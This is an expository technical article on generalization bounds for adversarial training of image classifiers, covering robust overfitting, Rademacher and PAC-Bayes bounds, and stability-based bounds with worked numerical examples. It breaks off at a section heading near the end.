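# Generalization bounds for adversarial training, the training factors they single out, and how well they predict robust test loss

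## The gap between robust training loss and robust test loss

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, resistant to small malicious changes in its input. A network that labels ordinary photographs correctly will often mislabel one after an attacker shifts its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by attacking every image during training and fitting the model to the attacked versions. The resulting model usually withstands attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. Generalization bounds are theorems that put upper limits on this difference. Theorists have derived them for adversarial training since about 2018. Different families of bounds depend mainly on different features of training, including the size of the weights, the length of training,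 the step size and the curvature of the loss.

### Training against the worst case

Let w stand for the weights of the network, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th of n training images and its label, and ℓ for the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average of ℓ small. Adversarial training puts a second optimization inside the first, as Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write it:

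minimize over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with the maximum over all δᵢ such that ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the perturbation of image i, and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each color value runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

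For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed range and then repeats one step:

δ ← clip( δ + a · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The attack moves every value in that direction by a step size a, then clips any value that has left the allowed range. A typical attack takes ten steps of size 2/255. After the last step, the training algorithm holds the perturbations fixed, averages the gradient with respect to w over a batch of b images, and moves the weights against that average with step size α. The algorithm runs a new attack for each batch because the weights have changed. With ten attack steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead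 of one.

PGD does not always find the worst perturbation, so the loss it gives is a lower bound on the true maximum. For the same reason, published figures for robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, can be too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. In 45 of 49 cases, one of the four attacks alone gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. Most current figures for robust accuracy come from AutoAttack.

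The robust loss of an example is its loss after the worst allowed perturbation. Averaged over the training set it gives the robust training loss, and averaged over examples the model has never seen it gives the robust test loss, which estimates the expected value over the whole distribution of images. The robust generalization gap is the second average minus the first. With two examples on each side:

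- Training examples with robust losses 0.2 and 0.4: robust training loss 0.3.
- New examples with robust losses 0.9 and 1.5: robust test loss 1.2, so the gap is 0.9.

Experimenters often report error rates or accuracies instead of losses, and the gap is then a difference in percentage points.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train large networks for as long as they can because performance on new data tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can increase robust test error, an effect they called robust overfitting. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) using stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights on one random batch of 128 images at a time. They started with a step size of 0.1 and cut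 it tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

The same thing happened on three other image datasets. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error during training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Best error | Final error |
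|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet row comes from a different procedure, in which Rice and colleagues continued training a robust network that another group had released. The final error there varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost nine points. On CIFAR-10, robust test error rose less under ℓ2 attacks, from 28.4% to 31.1%. Error on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell slightly over the same stretch of ℓ∞ training, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the rise in robust error.

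Because robust overfitting began right after the step-size cut, Rice and colleagues tried more gradual schedules. All of them produced robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the abrupt schedule's. On SVHN, where training started from a smaller step size of 0.01, the overfitting began before any cut. The cut therefore seems to trigger robust overfitting but not to be necessary for it.

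Early stopping, an old technique, was the remedy that worked. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. With a smaller, 18-layer residual network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, a variant that adds a penalty for predictions that differ between the clean and the attacked image, had looked like a clear advance, with a reported robust error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack.

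Other standard remedies did less. Masking random patches of the training images left a final error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images left 49.1%. Very strong penalties on the weights closed the gap between the training and test curves, but the robust test error ended up higher, so a small gap is useful only if the training loss is also low.

### The gap and the record today

Robust overfitting still occurs in plain adversarial training. Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The decline after that was mild at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and grew more severe as the radius increased to 8/255.

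*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports test accuracy and the gap for several training methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The training column below is the sum of the reported test accuracy and gap.

| Method | Training accuracy under attack | Test accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 74.48% | 49.46% | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 69.27% | 53.15% | 16.12 |
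| KL-PGD | 63.00% | 48.43% | 14.57 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 62.52% | 54.08% | 8.44 |
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Adversarial logit pairing trains on attacked images and penalizes the squared distance between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of each image. Its gap is a third as large as that of PGD training. About 12 points of the 16.6-point reduction come from a worse fit to the training images, and only 4.6 come from better test accuracy. KL-PGD, which uses the same attack as TRADES but trains with the ordinary loss, has a much smaller gap than PGD training and slightly lower test accuracy. Ordinary training has no gap because the attack succeeds on every training and test image.

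Some recent methods reduce the gap further. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a gap of 2.51 points on CIFAR-100 for its new method, compared with 14.32 for an earlier one.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the accuracy of the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The models average 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust one classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. Part of its robust accuracy comes from a step applied after training, described in *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024). This step suppresses small fluctuations of an already robust network's internal features around their means, and it raised accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial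 Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack without such a step.

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from more training data. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, learns from the CIFAR-10 training set and then produces millions more images to train on. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. In their comparison of methods, AutoAttack accuracy is about 55 to 58% without generated images and reaches 72.03% with 50 million, although the architectures also differ. Wu and colleagues kept the architecture and number of epochs fixed and changed only the mix of real and generated images. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% when nine in ten were generated.

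The extra data also changed the effect of long training. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and tested the last checkpoint. When they trained one network for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%. Whether longer training helps or hurts evidently depends on the amount of training data.

### What an upper bound on the gap means

An upper bound is an inequality of the form

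robust test loss − robust training loss ≤ B

where B is a formula in quantities such as the number of training examples, the perturbation radius or the number of steps. Some bounds hold on average over random draws of the training set. Others hold with a probability the user picks, say 95%. If the robust training loss is 0.4 and B comes to 0.3, the robust test loss is at most 0.7. It may well be 0.45, since the inequality puts no floor under the gap. When the loss is an error rate, which can never exceed 1, a value of B = 7 is true and useless. Such a bound is vacuous.

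The oldest way to obtain B is to measure the model's capacity, or how many different labelings of the data its weights could produce, and prove that the gap is small for all possible weights at once. A crude version of this approach penalizes large networks, but Rice and colleagues found that larger networks do better. Doubling the width of their CIFAR-10 network lowered the final robust test error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8%, although robust overfitting persisted at every width. Two other strategies use the weights that training actually reaches.

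#### Stability

Suppose someone replaces a single training image and trains again. If the new model behaves almost like the old one, no single image can have had much influence, and the model cannot have memorized its training set. Uniform stability makes this exact. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, state it as follows, with h for the robust loss and A(S) for the weights that algorithm A produces from training set S. The algorithm is s-uniformly stable if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every example z,

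E[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ s

where E averages over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the images. A theorem of Hardt, Recht and Singer from 2016 then says that the expected gap is at most s.

The proof replaces one training example zᵢ with a fresh one. The model trained on the new set was not trained on zᵢ, so its loss on zᵢ is, on average, a test loss. The original model's loss on zᵢ is a training loss. Because the two training sets differ in only one example, these two losses differ by at most s on average. Averaging the difference over all i gives the expected gap, which is therefore at most s.

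Stability proofs find s using the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A function of the weights has Lipschitz constant L if moving the weights by a distance d never changes its value by more than L·d. If L = 2 and the two training runs end with weights 0.05 apart, their losses on any image differ by at most 0.1. The proof therefore follows the two runs step by step and bounds how far apart their weights can get, which is why the formula includes the step size and the number of steps.

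#### PAC-Bayes

The PAC-Bayes approach replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks around it. The analyst fixes a distribution P over weights, called the prior, before seeing any data. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior, such as the trained weights plus random noise. The bound increases with the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P.

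Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, give the general form for the robust loss. With probability at least 1 − p,

average robust test loss ≤ average robust training loss + KL(Q‖P)/λ + λC²/(8n) + ln(1/p)/λ

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. C is the largest value the loss can take, n is the number of training examples, and λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses in advance. With the best λ, the last three terms add up to C·√((KL + ln(1/p))/(2n)). The best λ depends on the data, so the analyst can't choose it in advance, but proofs can get close to it while loosening the bound only slightly. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and C = 1, the sum is 0.1 if KL + ln(1/p) is 1,000, which is a useful guarantee, but it is 1 if KL + ln(1/p) is 100,000, which makes the bound vacuous.

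The bound on the gap depends heavily on the noise. If P is a Gaussian centered at zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and Q is the same Gaussian centered at the trained weights, the KL divergence is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2σ². For weights of length 10 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound is about 0.22. With σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the bound is about 2.2.

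More noise shrinks the KL term, but it also moves the weights further from the point where the training loss is low. How much this raises the loss depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature along its principal directions. If the eigenvalues add up to 40, noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.2 to the training loss. At a flatter minimum, more noise can be added for the same increase in loss, which is how flatness enters PAC-Bayes bounds.

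### Three tests for a bound

When B grows with some factor, people read the bound as advice to keep that factor small. Three questions help to decide whether a particular bound supports that advice.

The formula shows whether a factor appears in the bound and with what sign, though not always plainly. Stability bounds often contain the step size and the number of steps only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the bound unchanged. In the PAC-Bayes example, increasing the noise level σ lowers one term and raises another, so whether more noise tightens the bound depends on the starting value of σ.

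Some of the assumptions behind these bounds fail for real networks. Xiao and colleagues assume that one Lipschitz constant covers all weights and that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly as the weights and inputs change. The most common building block of image networks, the ReLU unit, breaks the smoothness assumption. It outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so its slope jumps at zero. Some of their theorems also require the loss to be convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. The general PAC-Bayes bound above requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit. When an assumption fails, the theorem is no longer evidence about that network, though the factor it singles out may still matter. Xu and Zhang argue that existing bounds for robust loss are often loose and rely on assumptions far from practice.

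The measured gap may grow more slowly than the bound. The upper bound of Xiao and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of steps T, whereas the matching term in their lower bound on how far two runs can drift apart grows only with √T. Over the CIFAR-10 schedule of Rice and colleagues, which has about 78,000 steps, these growth rates differ by a factor of about 280. Experiments have to settle which rate is closer, and to do so they have to measure the gap itself. When Rice and colleagues varied the starting step size, they reported the best robust test error, which was 47.4% at 0.06, 46.7% at 0.08 and at 0.1, 48.7% at 0.3 and 51.0% at 0.5. Test error is training error plus the gap, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two went up with large steps.

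Even a correct bound with realistic assumptions can rise while the gap stays the same. Suppose a classifier for images with two pixels answers "yes" when the score 3x₁ − x₂ is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower this score by at most 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The image (0.5, −0.2), correctly labelled "yes", has a score of 1.7, which is still 1.3 after the worst attack, so the answer doesn't change. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the score to 17 and the largest possible reduction to 4, so the answer is still "yes". The scaling doesn't change the answer for any other image either, with or without an attack, so the robust training error, the robust test error and the gap between them stay the same. But a theorem that bounds the gap by 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights would now give 0.8 instead of 0.08. If the true gap is 0.03, both bounds are correct,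 but scaling the weights down to lower the bound would not reduce the gap.

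## Bounds from weight norms, input dimension and sample size

In the two-pixel example, the attacker could lower the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The earliest generalization bounds for adversarial training, from 2018, start from that calculation. They cover every model in a class at once, such as all linear classifiers with weights below a given size. They depend on the size of the weights, the number of input values and the number of training examples.

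### Linear classifiers

To measure how flexible a class of functions is, attach a random sign ξᵢ to each training example, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function whose values match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is the average score of the best match:

Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

A class containing a single function has complexity 0, since random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training set has complexity 1, which means it can fit pure noise. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity for values taken after the worst allowed perturbation. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use it to bound the gap. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 95% every function in the class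 satisfies

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + 2·Rad(robust losses) + 3·√(ln 40/(2n))

The last term is only 0.018 for 50,000 examples, so the complexity decides whether the bound is useful.

For a linear classifier we can work the complexity out by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the classifier is right. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, which leaves

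worst-case margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For other attacks the dual norm takes the place of ‖w‖₁. The dual norm of w is the largest score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so the random signs multiply it only through their average v = (1/n)Σᵢξᵢ. With u = (1/n)Σᵢξᵢyᵢxᵢ, the complexity of the worst-case margins is

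E[ max over w of ( ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ ) ]

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima. Maximizing ⟨w, u⟩ alone gives the ordinary complexity without an attack. Maximizing −εv‖w‖₁ alone gives zero when v is positive, because w = 0 is then the best choice, and ε|v| times the largest possible ‖w‖₁ when v is negative. By symmetry v is negative no more than half the time, and |v| averages at most 1/√n. Therefore

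Rad(attacked) ≤ Rad(clean) + (ε/(2√n)) · (largest ‖w‖₁ in the class)

Suppose the class contains all weight vectors of Euclidean length at most R. The largest ‖w‖₁ is then R√d, where d is the number of input values, and a vector with equal weights attains it. The attack adds εR√d/(2√n). If the loss changes by at most L per unit of margin, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the margins.

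Yin and colleagues proved this for ℓ∞ attacks with a constant twice as large, and Khim and Loh independently derived a similar upper bound the same year. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) halved the constant and generalized the bound to ℓr attacks and weights limited in the ℓq norm, replacing √d with the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/q). *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) still describes this as the best-known result for the linear case.

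Awasthi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. The attacked complexity is always at least the clean complexity, and at least the added term divided by √2. Better proofs could therefore improve the formula only by a constant factor.

The table gives the added term for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 50,000 training examples and input values between 0 and 1. MNIST is a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

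| Inputs | d | Added term if ‖w‖₂ ≤ 10 | Added term if ‖w‖₁ ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.020 | 0.0007 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.039 | 0.0007 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.272 | 0.0007 |

The last column shows why both papers recommend limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights against ℓ∞ attacks. More generally, Awasthi and colleagues advise a norm for which 1/r + 1/q is at least 1, since the dimension then drops out of the bound. But a limit of 10 on ‖w‖₁ allows far fewer classifiers than a limit of 10 on ‖w‖₂. If a good classifier has to spread its weight evenly over all the inputs, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ1 limit has to grow with the dimension, and so does the bound. The recommendation helps when a few inputs carry most of the information.

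With R = 10 and CIFAR-10 images whose color values have a root mean square of 0.5, the clean complexity lies between 0.88 and 1.24. The attack adds at most 0.039, less than 5% of the clean complexity. If higher resolution leaves the typical pixel value unchanged, both terms grow with √d, so the attack's share stays small. That share grows with dimension only if the Euclidean length of the inputs grows more slowly than √d.

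Yin and colleagues tested that case. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at three resolutions, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and rescaled the pixels so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. A linear classifier can keep its score by giving each copy half the original weight, but the attacker can then change that score by twice as much. Enlarging the images therefore had the same effect as doubling ε, so this part of the experiment confirms the dependence on ε√d but doesn't separate the effect of d from that of ε.

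In the same paper, a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network under PGD. The plots show only the gap, however, and Rice and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that strong weight penalties can close the gap while raising robust test error.

### When robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning gets harder as the input dimension d grows, for one simple distribution. An upper bound that grows with d would not prove this. In that distribution, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. σ may be much larger, up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

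One example is enough for ordinary classification. Suppose d = 10,000, the entries of θ are ±1, σ = 5, and the weight vector w is the single training example multiplied by its label. The margin on a new example averages about 10,000, because the contributions of θ add up across coordinates while the noise mostly cancels. The margin's standard deviation is only about 2,550, so errors are very rare.

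An attack with ε = 0.25 makes this classifier misclassify roughly half of all examples. The noise in w cancels in the score but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums the absolute values of the entries. Here ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, so the attack reduces the margin by about 10,170. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in w. The attack then reduces the margin by only about 5,380, and the remaining margin of 4,620 is more than three standard deviations above zero.

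The same reasoning gives the general rate. Averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each weight, and the attack is harmless only if εσ/√n is small, which requires n to be of order ε²σ². With σ proportional to d^(1/4), this is

n of order ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for radii between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples from this distribution, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, whether it trains a linear classifier or a neural network.

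However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because a perturbation smaller than 1 never changes a coordinate's sign. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why robust training generalizes so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

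Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, find that in the Gaussian model, about √d additional unlabeled examples can close the gap between standard and robust learning when they are labeled by a classifier fitted to the labeled data. In practice, methods of this type usually replace the fresh examples with altered copies of training images, which contain less new information than the theorem assumes. The gains from millions of generated images fit the general prediction that robustness needs more data, but nobody knows whether the √d rate holds for photographs.

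### Deep networks

No simple formula gives the worst input perturbation for a deep network. Yin and colleagues therefore used a surrogate, a loss that is easier to compute and never smaller than the robust loss. They bounded robust test error using the surrogate's training loss, which can be much higher than the robust training loss. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss itself for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound contains the factor 1 + √(d(m+1)·ln 36), where d is the input dimension and m is the number of hidden units. This factor exceeds 1,000 for CIFAR-10 inputs and 100 hidden units.

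For ordinary training of deeper networks, Neyshabur and colleagues had found a short PAC-Bayes proof in 2017. It has three steps:

1. Take the Gaussian prior and posterior from the earlier PAC-Bayes example, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight (correlated noise is also possible). A larger σ gives a smaller KL divergence.
2. Choose σ so that the noise usually changes every margin by less than γ/2, for some chosen γ. In a network with several classes, the margin is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. Noise this small can't turn a training example with a margin above γ into an error.
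3. Work out which σ achieves this. If noise adds a small matrix Uᵢ to each weight matrix Wᵢ, the margin on an input of length at most M changes by at most 2eM · ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σ(‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂), where e ≈ 2.718.

Here ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which Wᵢ can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input.

The third step compares two networks on the same input, which the inner maximum made difficult. After the noise changes the weights, the attacker chooses a different perturbation, so the noisy and original networks receive different inputs. Their outputs could then differ a lot even if the noise is tiny. In 2018, Farnia, Zhang and Tse avoided this problem by assuming that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at least some κ everywhere near the data. Their bound contains ε/κ, so it becomes infinite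 as κ approaches zero.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removed the assumption by comparing the two networks' worst-case margins instead of their output vectors. Suppose the original network's lowest margin near some image is 1.0, and the noisy network's lowest is 0.7, at a point z. The original network's margin at z is at least 1.0, so the noise lowered the margin at z by at least 0.3. In general, the worst-case margins of two networks never differ by more than their ordinary margins do at one of the two attacked inputs. Attacked inputs have length at most M + ε, so the third step works with M + ε in place of M.

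The resulting bound holds for all weights at once with probability at least 1 − p:

robust test error ≤ robust training margin error + O( √( [ (M+ε)² · k² · m · ln(km) · Φ + ln(kn/p) ] / (γ²n) ) )

Φ = ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σ( ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂² )

- The robust training margin error is the share of training images whose margin is γ or less after the worst attack.
- M is the largest Euclidean length of a clean input, and ε is the radius of an ℓ2 attack.
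- k is the number of layers, and m is the largest number of units in a layer.
- ‖Wᵢ‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Wᵢ.
- n is the number of training examples, and O(·) hides a constant factor.

For three layers, each with spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 4, the product is 2⁶ = 64, the sum is 3 × 4 = 12, and Φ is 768. Doubling every weight multiplies Φ by 64 and its square root by 8. But in a ReLU network without bias terms, all the scores grow by a factor of 8, so γ can grow eightfold without changing the training margin error. The bound then stays the same, apart from the small logarithmic term. Dividing by the margin thus avoids the fault of the two-pixel bound, which rose when the weights were only rescaled. The useful quantity is √Φ/γ, so smaller weights do not improve the bound if γ shrinks by the same factor as √Φ.

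With ε = 0, the formula becomes the 2017 bound for ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ2 norm of about 28 and an attack radius of 128/255, adding ε to M increases it by less than 2%. For an ℓ∞ attack, M and ε are measured by the largest single coordinate, and the formula multiplies their sum by √d. A radius of 8/255 then increases the sum by about 3%. The √d factor agrees with a lower bound by Yin and colleagues, who showed that the complexity of deep networks under ℓ∞ attack must contain a term proportional to ε√(d/n).

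So the perturbation radius term in the formula cannot explain a robust gap several times the ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights, because adversarial training produces a larger Φ than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their bound was about 45 times larger for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one, although both values were far too large to guarantee anything. Comparing two networks can't show that a larger Φ causes the larger gap, because a harder task might raise both.

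### Two results from 2026

The bounds so far charge for the size of the model class. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, allow every possible classifier and charge for the difference between the training sample and the population. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the training examples to turn them into the full distribution. Changing a label counts as a distance of 1. For the classifier with the lowest robust training loss,

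its robust test loss − the lowest achievable robust test loss ≤ 2 · max(2, L_c) · (Wasserstein distance)

where L_c depends on how the attack is penalized. The left side is the excess loss over the best classifier and not the gap itself.

The theorem requires a softened attack, in which the attacker incurs a penalty that rises smoothly with distance. With a hard limit on the perturbation, a tiny change in the data can make the risk jump. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the attacker can move each point by up to 1, measured as the sum of horizontal and vertical distance. All three points can reach the origin, where the classifier can only guess, so the best achievable error is 2/3. If the third point shifts left by any amount, however small, it can no longer meet the others, and the error drops to 1/3. The Wasserstein distance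 between the two datasets can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed multiple of it can bound the jump.

The expected Wasserstein distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the input dimension, when d is at least three. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 50,000^(−1/3,072), or 0.996, so the data hardly reduce the bound. A second version of the bound replaces d with the dimension of the set the data lie on. If images occupied a 20-dimensional set, halving the bound would still take about a million times as much data. A useful guarantee for images has to assume something about the model as well as the data.

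One such assumption is smoothness. The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 for a broad family of distributions, applies to models whose training error on noisy labels is below the noise level. Such a model needs on the order of n·d parameters, about 154 million for CIFAR-10, to have a small Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. Wu and colleagues later showed that for general distributions the Lipschitz constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has.

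More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to the robust generalization gap. They use the squared loss, and let σ² be the label noise that no model can predict. The robust test loss is at least σ². An attack of radius ε moves the output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√(clean training loss) + Lε)². Hence

robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − ( √(clean training loss) + Lε )²

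With σ² = 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Unlike the other inequalities here, this one bounds the gap from below, so a smooth model that has memorized label noise cannot have a small gap. More and colleagues combine this lower bound with a Rademacher upper bound and again get the rate n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with small robust loss, the minimum L also depends on the radius ε, and it falls as ε grows because a larger ε weakens the lower bound. With noise-free labels the lower bound is never above zero, so the result is of little use for datasets whose labels are almost all correct.

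### Where step size and batch size come in

None of these formulas includes the step size α, the batch size b or the number of steps. The norm-based bounds hold for all weights in a class, whichever algorithm found them, so two training runs that end at the same weights get the same bound even if their step sizes differ. The Wasserstein bound doesn't depend on the training algorithm either, because it applies to an exact minimizer over all classifiers.

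Training settings can still matter through the weights they produce. The deep-network bound would support using a larger step size only if this led to a smaller √Φ/γ at a similar robust training margin error. Similarly, it would support early stopping only if √Φ/γ grew during the epochs in which robust overfitting sets in. The bound can't establish either condition because it applies to all weights, regardless of how gradient descent reaches them.

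## The stability bound: step size, number of steps and perturbation radius

Stability bounds account for how the model is trained. Their proofs limit how far apart the weights of two training runs can be after T steps if the datasets differ in a single example. Both runs start from the same weights and process the examples in the same order. If their final weights are at most d apart on average, the expected generalization gap is at most L·d, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

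### Smooth losses and losses with kinks

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, did this for ordinary training. They assumed that the loss is convex and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β·d when the weights move by a distance d. For such a loss, a gradient step on the same example never moves two weight vectors further apart if the step size α is at most 2/β. For example, the one-dimensional loss w²/2 has β = 1, and a step of size 0.5 halves every weight, so weights of 1.0 and 1.2 move to 0.5 and 0.6, which are half as far apart.

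The two runs can therefore separate only at a step that uses the replaced example. No gradient is longer than L, so such a step adds at most 2αL to the distance. If each step draws one of the n examples at random, it draws the replaced one with probability 1/n. The expected distance then grows by at most 2αL/n per step, and

gap ≤ (2L²/n) · Σα_t

where α_t is the step size at step t. The bound grows with the length of training but shrinks with the number of examples.

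Without smoothness, even a shared example can drive the runs apart. The loss |w| has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Two runs at 0.01 and −0.01 that take a step of size 0.1 end up at −0.09 and 0.09, so their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that convexity still limits the damage. Two gradients of a convex function never point the runs directly away from each other, so the runs separate only by overshooting or by moving sideways. As a result, each shared step adds at most 4L²α² to the squared distance, and the distance from this source grows with √T. For a constant step size their bound is

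gap ≤ 4L² · (α√T + αT/n)

The √T term does not shrink with more data. If training makes one pass over the data with the standard step size, proportional to 1/√n, this term alone makes the bound vacuous. Bassily and colleagues recovered a useful guarantee by taking n² much smaller steps, which would be 2.5 billion steps for CIFAR-10.

Xing, Song and Cheng applied this bound to adversarial training in 2021 because the robust loss has kinks. But the formula does not contain the perturbation radius ε. In their 2022 stability paper, Xiao and colleagues object that it gives the same value both when ε is close to zero, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training, and when ε is 16/255, where robust generalization is very poor.

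### Why the robust loss is approximately smooth

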